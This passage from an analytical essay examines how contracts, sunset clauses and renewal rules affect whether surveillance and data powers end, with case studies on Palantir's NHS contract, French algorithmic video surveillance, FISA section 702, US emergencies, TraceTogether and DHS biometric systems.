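The NHS can probably recover its data and much of the design, but it would have to rebuild a good deal of what runs on Palantir's software, and nobody told the committee how much. The committee's chair, Layla Moran, suggested that the NHS would not know the effect of leaving until it tried, and Hennessy agreed.

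The NHS is also losing people who could do the rebuilding. Ministers have told the care boards to cut their budgets or staff by about half, and Hennessy said some data specialists had taken voluntary redundancy. Bhayat accepted there would be fewer digital staff. Hennessy thought the failure to develop this workforce was one reason the NHS relied too much on its suppliers' skills.

### Counting back from the break date

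The "break clause" is a choice about whether to extend the contract, which began in March 2024 with a fixed term of three years. The government can extend it by two years, then by one year, then by another, for a total of seven. To decline the first extension, it has to give Palantir 90 days' notice, so it had to decide by December 2026 to leave in March 2027.

Continuing the contract was the practical default because no replacement was ready, although the clause, like a sunset clause, formally ends the contract unless someone acts to continue it. Letting the contract lapse without further help from Palantir would have left hospitals without a working platform in April 2027. The government could therefore use the clause safely only if it had begun preparing long before the notice was due.

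The time the NHS needs to change supplier depends on three stages: choosing a new supplier, moving each organisation's data and tools across, and running the two systems side by side until staff trust the new one. Bhayat said the first procurement took over 15 months, and the government expects the next one to take 18. Thompson said that leaving a supplier of this kind takes between one and three years, and he seems to have included the procurement in that.

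Nobody gave the committee separate figures for migration and parallel running, so the fourth row of the table below assumes six months for migration and three for parallel running. Six months is optimistic for migration, because it would mean moving 139 trusts at about 23 a month, and trusts joined the platform at about five a month on average between March 2024 and May 2026. The dates in the table count back from the end of March.

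| What the exit needs | Months | Latest start to leave by March 2027 | Latest start to leave by March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's shortest exit | 12 | March 2026 | March 2028 |
| Procurement at the first contract's pace, with no time to migrate | 15 | December 2025 | December 2027 |
| Procurement at the expected pace, with no time to migrate | 18 | September 2025 | September 2027 |
| The same, plus six months' migration and three of parallel running | 27 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
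| Thompson's longest exit | 36 | March 2024 | March 2026 |

On Thompson's longest estimate, the NHS would have had to start leaving in the month the contract began. On his shortest, it would have had to start in March 2026, but three months later Gill's officials were still saying they would finish their contract review in the autumn. The science committee made its recommendation just under ten months before the break date, which was already too late for an ordinary exit. Bhayat would not say whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027. Hennessy thought there was still time, but only if the NHS asked for something other than a single product that does everything.

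Starting earlier would not have removed every difficulty. Thompson said officials could work through the risks of moving only once they had run a procurement and knew the winner. On that view, a minister has to decide to leave before officials can work through those risks. Thompson also warned that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up, which would delay further benefits. Imperial College London will not deliver the final report of the independent evaluation that NHS England commissioned until 2029, so that report could not inform the choice.

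The government may have had a way around the timetable. Foxglove, a campaign group that wants Palantir out of the NHS, says the contract obliges the company to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after it ends. europeanpowell repeats this claim from a news site. It fits Thompson's evidence that government contracts routinely provide for help during a transition, although he gave no length for this one. If the contract had ended in March 2027, 24 months of support would have lasted until March 2029, the date to which ministers have now extended the contract. So if Foxglove is right, the government could have ended the contract and had just as long to find a successor. Ending it would also have committed the government to leaving, whereas an extension lets both sides carry on as before.

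### The decision in November 2026

According to The Week, the Financial Times reported in early November that ministers would keep Palantir because they had concluded that removing it would be "too disruptive". James Frith, who had succeeded Gill, told the Commons on 16 November that the contract would run until 2029 and that the extension was "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that formal procurement will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith promised a focus on open standards and said the NHS should avoid depending on any single technology, but he did not say whether Palantir could bid.

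Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. The Good Law Project called the announcement "an incredible government climbdown" (The New Arab, *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*). Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers could have told Palantir that day that its contract was ending. Palantir welcomed the decision.

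It seems that by the autumn of 2026 ministers could not have replaced the platform by March 2027 without more disruption than they were willing to accept. The extension was reportedly meant to avoid disruption, and in a statement Frith treated dependence on Palantir as something to escape. The extension alone does not prove that the NHS was locked in, because a government may keep a supplier whose product it likes, and Gill had said she was happy with the platform. Officials had known the March 2027 date since the contract began, so much of the disruption from switching was avoidable.

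The new timetable has the same problem. If procurement starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will end around the start of 2029, leaving three months for migration and parallel running before the contract ends. If it starts in December 2027, it will end after the contract does. Frith may have meant the 18 months to include migration, but the first procurement took more than 15 months without any migration. The contract's two remaining one-year options would let a later government keep Palantir until March 2031.

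If Palantir does bid, it will also have an advantage over every rival, because the NHS would not have to pay to move to a new system. Trusts that join the platform before then will add to that advantage. The Good Law Project wants the government to help NHS organisations choose other systems now, which would reduce the number that have to move when the contract ends. Switching should be easiest for trusts that hardly use Palantir's apps, and hardest for those that had no good system before. The 2029 date will be in doubt if formal procurement has not begun by the end of September 2027, because an 18-month process could not then finish before the contract ends.

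## Algorithmic video surveillance in France after the Olympics

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed the police and several other services to run AI software on live images from security cameras. The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025 and, like Palantir's NHS contract, would lapse unless someone acted to continue it. It did lapse, and the government's first attempt to prolong it failed on a point of parliamentary procedure. A second attempt went into the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which parliament adopted in February 2026. Money had little to do with this, since the government had committed less than €900,000 to the software by January 2025. Users could also switch the software off whenever they liked. The French case is therefore a useful test of whether a surveillance power that is cheap and technically easy to remove is also easy to end politically.

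### What the law allowed

The software analyses camera footage and alerts a human operator when it detects one of eight events: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, a sudden crowd movement, an overly dense crowd, or a fire. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), describes the legal limits. The police could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. They could use it at the venues, nearby, and on the public transport serving them. The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal information. An alert could not by itself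 justify a decision about anyone. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most.

Towns such as Nice and Marseille had bought similar systems before 2023, and the national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, had started their own programmes. It was unclear whether these systems and programmes were legal. A summary published by the Sénat describes the 2023 law as a framework for practices already under way.

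The government's reasons were partly practical. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. After security failures at the Champions League football final in May 2022, a government inquiry and two Senate committees recommended a legal basis for the software before the Olympics. Officials also wanted to encourage French manufacturers.

The law permitted a few uses, which made it clearer that others were illegal. SNCF and RATP cancelled tests of software that could search for a person by the colour of their clothes. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, explains in *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) that a town may not even use such software to detect fly-tipping unless a specific law allows it. The software was therefore illegal by default, and its supporters had to win a vote to keep using it.

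Five associations, writing as the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), argued that the experiment was unconstitutional. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld it, according to the Council's commentary, with the reservation that a prefect must withdraw an authorisation immediately once the conditions for it no longer hold. The Council's reasons for upholding it included the restriction to certain events, the ban on facial recognition and the requirement of constant human control.

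### What the evaluation found

The law required an evaluation before the experiment ended, and a decree assigned it to a committee with an independent chair and two groups of members. The first group was independent and included four members of parliament, specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties, and a mayor whose town had not taken part. The second represented the users, including the police, SNCF and RATP. The interior ministry official who chaired the experiment's steering committee was allowed to sit in the second group, so someone running the experiment could also help evaluate it.

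The committee settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony and after the ministry had chosen the suppliers. It mainly assessed Wintics's software, because only Cannes used software from a second supplier, Videtics, and nobody used the third supplier's. At its largest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in some 70 places, over about thirty events.

The table gives the number of alerts and the share that were false alarms, where users counted them. The SNCF figures cover 56 days of use at six events.

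| Event | Results | Committee's view of the detection |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics: 1,546 alerts, 21% false. SNCF: 893 alerts, 26% false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Going the wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics: 346 alerts, 12% false. Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 10% false | Broadly satisfactory |
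| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false. RATP, Olympics: no alerts | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics: 193 alerts, 78% false. SNCF: 629 alerts, 67% false | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes only: many false alarms, fewer in later tests | Uneven |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground | Paris police gave up after the set-up phase | Very unsatisfactory |

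Many of the software's errors were basic. It mistook car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a fallen person. It also mistook benches, bins and puddles for abandoned luggage, and sometimes did the same with people sitting still, including homeless people. That last error is more serious than a wasted alert because it could send guards towards people who were only sitting in a station.

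The better figures are also less informative than they look, because a false-alarm rate does not measure how many real events the software missed. To find that out, someone has to watch the same footage or stage events in front of the cameras. The committee asked for both, but users seldom checked for misses. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. Users had also set some thresholds so high that the software rarely gave an alert, which keeps the number of false alarms low even if detection is poor.

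Correct alerts could also be useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were about cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only 21 useful. RATP received 1,569 correct alerts of all kinds and passed 14 to its security control room. At the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required anyone to intervene. Cannes police went out to check only one alert, at the Christmas market, which was about a blunt katana won at the funfair.

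The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". It thought the software was most useful for spotting intruders in large areas with few guards but someone close enough to respond. The software was least useful where police were already everywhere, as they were at most Olympic sites, so the Games that had justified the experiment were a poor place to try it.

### Two attempts to prolong the experiment

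In early 2025, while parliament was considering a bill on transport security, the government proposed extending the experiment. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*, which deputies adopted, moved the end date from 31 March 2025 to 31 December 2027 and the deadline for the government's evaluation report to three months before the new end date.

The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 (Bouloux, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a question to the interior minister). Under the constitution, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the original bill, and the Council found that the extension had none, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights association that opposes the software. The rest of the transport law took effect without the extension (Journal officiel, *Loi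 n° 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025*, 2025). The experiment had expired three weeks before the ruling.

For at least ten months, the French police had no legal power to use the software in real time, and no supplier or department could prevent that. The experiment was therefore not locked in, on the definition used so far. But the Council had ruled only on the government's choice of bill for the extension. It had already accepted the power itself in 2023, so the government could try again in a more suitable bill.

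Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, in the French Alps, extended the experiment with algorithmic video surveillance, according to an Assemblée nationale report. *Amendement n° CL3* (Allemand, Vicot and colleagues, 2025), proposed by Socialist deputies led by Marie-José Allemand, would have limited the new power to the duration of the Games themselves, but the law committee rejected it. The Assembly adopted the bill on 3 February 2026 and the Senate two days later. The experiment has a legal basis again unless the joint committee of the two chambers removed article 35 in the final negotiations.

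The two attempts show that an end date alone can be a weak safeguard. The lapse in 2025 did not stop supporters from bringing the power back as soon as they found a suitable bill, and opponents have to defeat every such attempt to keep it out of law.

### Whether the results made a difference

The evaluation committee made no recommendation on whether to end the experiment, extend it or make it permanent, because it considered this a political choice. It also thought the trial was too narrow to show whether AI was useful in video surveillance generally. In *Rapport d'information*, the senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) similarly found the results too limited to justify making the experiment permanent or abandoning it, but they thought several points favoured extending it.

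Some people had made up their minds before the committee reported. The Paris prefect of police had told deputies that he was very much in favour of renewal. In June 2023, before the first test, the Senate had adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public places. The committee cites this bill as an example of proposals to bring algorithmic video surveillance into general use.

There is a good argument for giving the software more time. Users set it up in a hurry, and the law allowed them to use it only around particular events, often for a few days. In Cannes it worked better at the Christmas market than at the festival, because the town had chosen better camera positions and the supplier had adjusted the settings. The rapporteur on the 2030 bill told the Assemblée nationale's law committee in December 2025 that the software had had too little time in 2024. The police would probably learn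 more from a longer trial at ordinary events than they did from the Olympics.

But that argument supports a better trial, and the 2025 amendment proposed the same trial with later dates. It did not require users to count missed events, and it did not drop the two kinds of detection that had worked worst, though the government could have done that separately because the list of events is in a decree. Parliament had also never set a minimum level of performance for the experiment to continue. Without one, poor results are a reason to test the software for longer, while good results are still a reason to keep it. The evaluation may have helped to keep the power temporary, since both extensions were for another experiment, but it does not seem to have affected whether the government asked to extend it.

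The committee's evaluation also had little effect on supporters' claims. A bill in the Assemblée nationale to allow the software on public transport states that France had tested it "successfully" at the Olympics and that it was proven effective. The committee's figures don't support this for most of the eight events.

### New purposes for the same cameras

La Quadrature du Net (2023) warned deputies before the vote that the government was using an "experiment" to legalise algorithmic surveillance, and argued for a ban. It said nobody could show that the software was strictly necessary for the Olympics, and it objected to legalising the technology one use at a time. CNIL accepted that a law could authorise some uses, but its opinion on the bill called even an experimental deployment a turning point. Writing about facial recognition in 2019, CNIL had warned that experiments must not serve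 to accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

The users' wishes give these worries some support. A police operator suggested to the committee that the software might help at demonstrations, for example when a march suddenly changes direction. Officials in Cannes hoped to detect guns in areas with drug dealing, and RATP mentioned pickpockets. None of these uses was part of the experiment, and the committee found no case in which anyone had used the software for a purpose the law did not allow. All of them are understandable things for a police force or a transport operator to want. Such a tool spreads partly because each new use can be defended separately and the cameras are already there.

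Each addition costs little. RATP and SNCF ran the software on their existing cameras. The sponsors of a Sénat bill argue that new cameras often include the function and installers merely leave it switched off, so there is no technical obstacle to using it everywhere. They present this as a reason to legalise it, but it also means that the law is almost the only limit on the software's use.

Legislators have already tried to loosen these limits. In 2026, deputies proposed an amendment to a later bill that would run the experiment until the end of 2030 (Assemblée nationale). Their statement of its purpose still mentioned terrorism and serious threats to people's safety but left out sporting, recreational and cultural events. Deputies from the left-wing party La France Insoumise instead proposed an amendment to repeal article 10 of the 2023 law (Assemblée nationale).

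The limits are still not perfectly enforced. The committee saw signs that some local authorities were still using illegal systems, and that companies that had not won the national contract were still offering them. From November 2023 to December 2024, CNIL inspected Briefcam, a program that police use to search recorded footage in criminal investigations. The inspection ended with formal notices to the interior ministry and six towns. The ministry had not recognised which legal rules applied to such programs until 2023. It had sent CNIL some of the required declarations years late and had never sent others.

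### Surveillance and its suppliers in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman examined a stronger form of the same process. They asked whether facial recognition helps China's government stay in control, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make the technology. If both are true, the government and the companies each have a reason to support the other.

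A group of economists combined data on Chinese AI companies, government procurement contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had acquired more of the technology than in places that had acquired less. After winning government contracts, companies developed more software than before, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable loss.

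The second of these findings is the least certain. Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random, and a city that buys a lot of it may also have hired more police or made more arrests. The finding about companies is easier to accept because a large customer can be expected to help a supplier grow.

It is also the part that applies best to France. French officials wanted the experiment to help domestic industry, and the Senate bill warns that France will have no innovation in this field if its rules stay so strict. Once companies and jobs depend on a surveillance power, ending it does economic harm, whether or not the power improves security. So far that harm must be small, because the whole experiment was worth less than €1 million. The law also barred suppliers from training their software on footage from the experiment, which would have been valuable to them.

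The political half of the Chinese loop does not apply to France in the same way. French police could not use the software to identify protesters, and the committee found no sign that it had discouraged people from moving about freely. Voters can replace the government, and associations can criticise the software publicly and give evidence to the committee that evaluates it. These differences matter more than judicial review, which has given less protection than the 2025 ruling might suggest. The Constitutional Council blocked the extension because of the bill it was in, and had upheld the power itself two years earlier, partly because of the limits on it. If parliament removed the restriction to particular events, the Council would have one fewer reason to accept the power.

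## Emergency powers that ended and emergency powers that stayed

Legislatures often put sunset clauses like the one in France's video-surveillance law into emergency laws, so that powers people accept in a crisis do not outlast the crisis. Some of these powers have ended on time, but others are still in force after decades of renewals. Four examples had quite different rules: national emergencies in the United States, Britain's Coronavirus Act, Singapore's contact-tracing system, and section 702, an American surveillance law. Nobody designed them with AI in mind, but the two American laws date from 1976 and 2008, so they show how end dates work over a much longer period than the French experiment covers.

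### Who has to act

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found that the United States was still legally in four outdated states of emergency. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banks in 1933, Harry Truman another, and Richard Nixon the other two, according to Little in History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and made new ones expire after a year unless the president renews them. While an emergency lasts, the president has special powers under other laws, most often to freeze foreign property and block trade.

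Under this rule, an emergency ends by default, but the person who holds the powers needs only a short notice to renew it. The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. On 3 November 2026 President Trump extended it for another year. According to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), he did so because relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the United States is still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

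Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, which the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change anyone's legal position by such a vote without sending the measure to the president. Congress therefore changed the procedure in 1985, and the president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

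The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a newsletter article, puts the number now in force at 48. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* makes it possible to check how the older ones ended. The Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, campaigns for tighter limits on such powers. Its table opens with 33 declarations made between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. By June 2026:

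- presidents had revoked 22 of them;
- nine were still in force;
- one had expired in 2013 because the president did not renew it;
- one, an Iran order from 1980, had an unclear status, since no president seems to have either renewed or ended it.

The emergency that expired protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons, and another emergency, declared a year earlier, already covered the same property. So the annual deadline did not clearly take away a power in any of the 33 cases. The deadline was also not always enforced. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but presidents have kept renewing it.

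Even so, presidents revoked 17 of the 33 emergencies from this period within ten years, contrary to the common complaint that emergencies never end. In four of those cases, though, the revoking order declared a new emergency on the same subject. All 33 had the same renewal rule, so the rule cannot explain why some ended and others did not. The purpose of each emergency seems to be a better explanation. Presidents ended the sanctions on Nicaragua, Panama and South Africa after political change in those countries, while several of the surviving emergencies deal with terrorism, drug trafficking or weapons proliferation, which have no obvious end. The count excludes later emergencies, which are numerous and have had less time to end. Trump alone had declared 21 over his two terms when WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* appeared.

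A president can end any of these emergencies with a signature, but Congress is very nearly locked in. It gave away a power by ordinary majority and now needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave legislators a larger part in renewal. Parliament passed it in three days in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers. Section 98 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether those powers should continue. If it voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them. The motion covered all the temporary powers together, so an MP who objected to one could only vote against them all. The Commons approved the motion each time, in September 2020, March 2021 and October 2021.

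Ministers gave up some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. A few lasted six months longer, including the use of video and audio links in criminal courts. The links were reasonable to keep, and parliament had to pass a new law, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, to make them permanent.

The British design probably deserves less credit than it seems to. The six-monthly votes never ended any of the powers, and ministers already wanted to drop the restrictions by the time the two years were up, so nobody knows whether the end date would have held if the government had wanted to keep the powers. Ministers also imposed the most drastic measures, the lockdowns in England, mainly under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no end date and remains in force.

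### Eighteen years of renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a harder test, because the government has always wanted to keep it. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad through American communications companies. A special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time, but it does not approve each target. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search these messages without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches.

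The surveillance power in section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) began as a temporary measure. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration intercepted communications without going to the FISA court. The practice became public in 2005, and in 2007 the court began to require approval for each target. The administration said this left a gap in its intelligence, and Congress passed a stopgap law that would last 180 days. Congress replaced that law with section 702 in July 2008 and has set a new end date at every renewal since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

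| Congress acted | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created section 702 |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Required rules for searching the data and limited the FBI's searches |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None (part of the annual defence bill) |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tightened FBI searches, widened what agencies could collect and from whom |
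| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

The end dates did not stop the programme before 2026, but they gave Congress regular chances to change it, and nearly all the changes to section 702 have come at renewals. The 2024 law shows that Congress can use these chances to expand powers as well as restrict them. Under it, FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, or from the deputy director if the person is a politician or journalist. The law also banned agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target. However, it added drug trafficking to the subjects they may investigate, let them check all foreigners travelling to the United States, and extended the duty to cooperate to many more companies with access to communications equipment.

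In a fact sheet, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, says the 2024 law contains more than 50 reforms that protect civil liberties. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, told Congress that the same law vastly expanded the programme's potential reach. Both descriptions are fair, and they cover different parts of the law.

For almost two decades, members of both parties have tried and failed to add a warrant requirement for searches for information about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued in January 2026 that the government should not need a second permission to look at information it has already lawfully collected. Other officials have said these searches usually come early in an investigation, before the FBI has the evidence a judge would want. In February 2025, a federal district court held that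 the Constitution generally requires a warrant for such a search, but it let prosecutors use the evidence in that case because the agents had acted in good faith.

### The lapse of 2026

Trump wanted the surveillance powers renewed for 18 months without changes. House leaders first offered a five-year renewal with modest reforms, then the 18-month one. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the shorter renewal early on 17 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that the House agreed to a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m. At the end of the month the House passed a three-year renewal with some reforms, but Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes that bill as dead on arrival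 in the Senate, which sent back another short extension.

On 5 June the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the House's renewal of Section 702. On 11 June the House failed to pass a third short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the loss of Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The power had not changed since April 2024, but some who had voted for it no longer trusted the people who would use it.

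The surveillance continued because, under the original 2008 law, any court order already in force runs until its own expiry date, even if Congress lets the section lapse. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, a few weeks before the section was due to end, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. The same thing nearly happened two years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) cites news reports that the court gave a one-year approval on 5 April 2024, two weeks before that year's deadline. Powers with this kind of end date can therefore last up to a year beyond it.

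This grace period is well justified, because an abrupt stop could interrupt investigations already under way. It may also have made the lapse possible, because a member of Congress who wanted a warrant requirement could hold out in June knowing that the agencies would lose very little for nine months. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case communications companies stopped cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) suggests that this danger is limited, since the court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

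After March the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target works for a foreign power. A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

### Renewal inside a larger bill

In November 2026 supporters hoped to add the renewal of section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections and would take control in January. Himes had urged the administration to renew section 702 before then, because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, said a renewal could pass that year only if Congress attached it to another bill.

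More than two dozen civil-liberties groups objected to including section 702 in the defence bill in a joint letter of 12 November. They argued that legislators would have to accept warrantless searches or vote against the whole bill, without ever voting on whether to require a warrant. Baratta (2026) makes a similar case in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. By 18 November the negotiators had not decided whether to include section 702.

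Supporters also have a serious argument. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, and a standalone bill had failed partly for reasons related to digital money. But Himes's own warning suggests that a separate vote in the new Congress would produce a different law. If so, attaching the renewal to the defence bill would decide which law passes as well as when.

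Attaching a power's renewal to another bill can help or hurt its chances. The defence bill of December 2023 extended section 702 by four months, but the currency ban helped to defeat its renewal in 2026. The first French extension had also failed, because it was attached to an unrelated bill. Attachment helps supporters when their opponents need the larger bill to pass.

### Evidence before the vote

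The 2024 law made better provision for evidence than the French one. It gave the Justice Department's inspector general 545 days to report on the FBI's searches, which put the deadline in October 2025, six months before section 702 was due to expire. It also required the inspector general to audit a sample of the agencies' targeting decisions every year, and the FBI to publish how often it searches for Americans. By contrast, a president who renews a national emergency does not have to produce an evaluation.

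The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The renewal cannot explain the whole drop, because the FBI had already adopted the approval rules that Congress wrote into law in 2024. The figures may also leave out some searches. Press reports in 2026 described a secret court ruling that criticised the agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that more than 99% of its searches follow the rules, but that percentage also leaves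 out anything the FBI does not record as a search.

Publishing the court's March order might settle how much the filters matter. In April Cotton and Warner asked the government to release it within 15 days, but the government had not done so by early December. Congress had arranged to receive evidence before each vote, but the government can withhold the part that might count against renewal.

The safeguards can also expire before the power does. The 2024 law required an audit of every FBI search about an American for at most two years. That requirement was due to end in April 2026, while collection could continue until March 2027. Patel says the FBI now voluntarily audits every search twice, but it could presumably stop without asking Congress.

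### Data that outlives the power

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. A phone app, or later a small token, exchanged Bluetooth signals with other users' devices. Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. Nearly 80% of residents had joined by 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Another minister then confirmed that they had already done so in a murder case.

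Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let police demand data for an investigation, and no law made an exception for TraceTogether, so the promise had no legal force. In February 2021 parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder and terrorism. This broke the original promise, but courts could enforce the new limit. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and said it had deleted all the data except that from the murder case.

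TraceTogether ended more completely than the other powers because the government disposed of the data as well as the system. Once it stopped tracing contacts, it had little reason to keep a record of who had been near whom. Intelligence agencies have more reason to keep old messages, which may still help with new investigations. The lapse of section 702 did not itself require them to delete anything, and they can keep searching what they hold while the court's order lasts. According to the civil-liberties groups' letter, reported in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, AI tools are also making it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data on a large scale. If that is right, messages collected under an expired power may reveal more about people than they did when the power was in force.

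Contracts can outlive an emergency. When the Coronavirus Act's powers expired, the NHS kept the pandemic data systems Palantir had supplied, because they did not depend on the Act. A legislature that wants a temporary power to end completely would also have to set dates for deleting the data and ending the contracts.

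## Central identity databases in the United States and India

When each public body keeps its own records, a later government can replace or close one set without disturbing the others. Pooling the records in one system makes this harder in two ways. Technically, many offices come to rely on the system, and a supplier may control a part that nobody else can maintain. Politically, a database covering most of a population can easily be used for new purposes, and the officials who use it will want to keep it. The technical difficulty is easier to see at the US Department of Homeland Security, and the political one in India, where the Supreme Court has tried to limit the national identity scheme.

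### Replacing IDENT

The Department of Homeland Security's Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT) began operating in 1994, before the department existed. IDENT compares fingerprints and faces with stored records, and other agencies use it to check travellers, visa applicants and immigrants. By 2023 it held more than 290 million identities, according to *Biometric Identity System* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

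In 2016 the department began the Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (HART) programme to replace IDENT. It planned to deliver HART in four stages for $4.7 billion, starting in December 2018. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the programme missed its schedule in 2017, 2020 and 2023 and exceeded its budget in 2020, and that the department set new targets three times. The current plan costs $2.9 billion including upkeep, but it covers only the first stage, which does IDENT's present job. The department has postponed the other three stages. It planned to finish the first stage and shut IDENT down by September 2026, more than seven years late.

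By the end of September 2025, HART had met none of its four main performance requirements. It had appeared to meet two in 2023 tests, but independent testers had not confirmed those results. Public records do not show that HART met its September 2026 date, according to *DHS faces widening vendor lock-in risks across biometric and identity systems*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update.

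Officials blamed late contracts, tight budgets, technical obstacles, an overly complex design and disputes with the contractor over what the requirements meant. Such problems are common in large projects, and 15 of the department's 19 major programmes with approved targets had revised them at least once. When a replacement is late, the old system has to stay, so ordinary mismanagement can produce lock-in even if nobody defends the old system. Government hiring freezes had also left HART's data architect post and four others empty.

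GAO's *Information Technology*, published in July 2025, gives the costs of an unnamed biometric system at the department. The system dates from 1994 and is almost certainly IDENT. It costs $156 million a year to run. Modernising it would cost $630 million and save about $2 million a month, so the savings would take about 26 years to cover the cost, ignoring interest.

A budget officer going by these figures would keep the old system. The better reasons to replace it are that its hardware is out of warranty, its storage is running short, and it has security weaknesses that the department can mitigate but not fix without modernising. A calculation of switching costs that omits these risks will favour the old system for as long as it keeps working.

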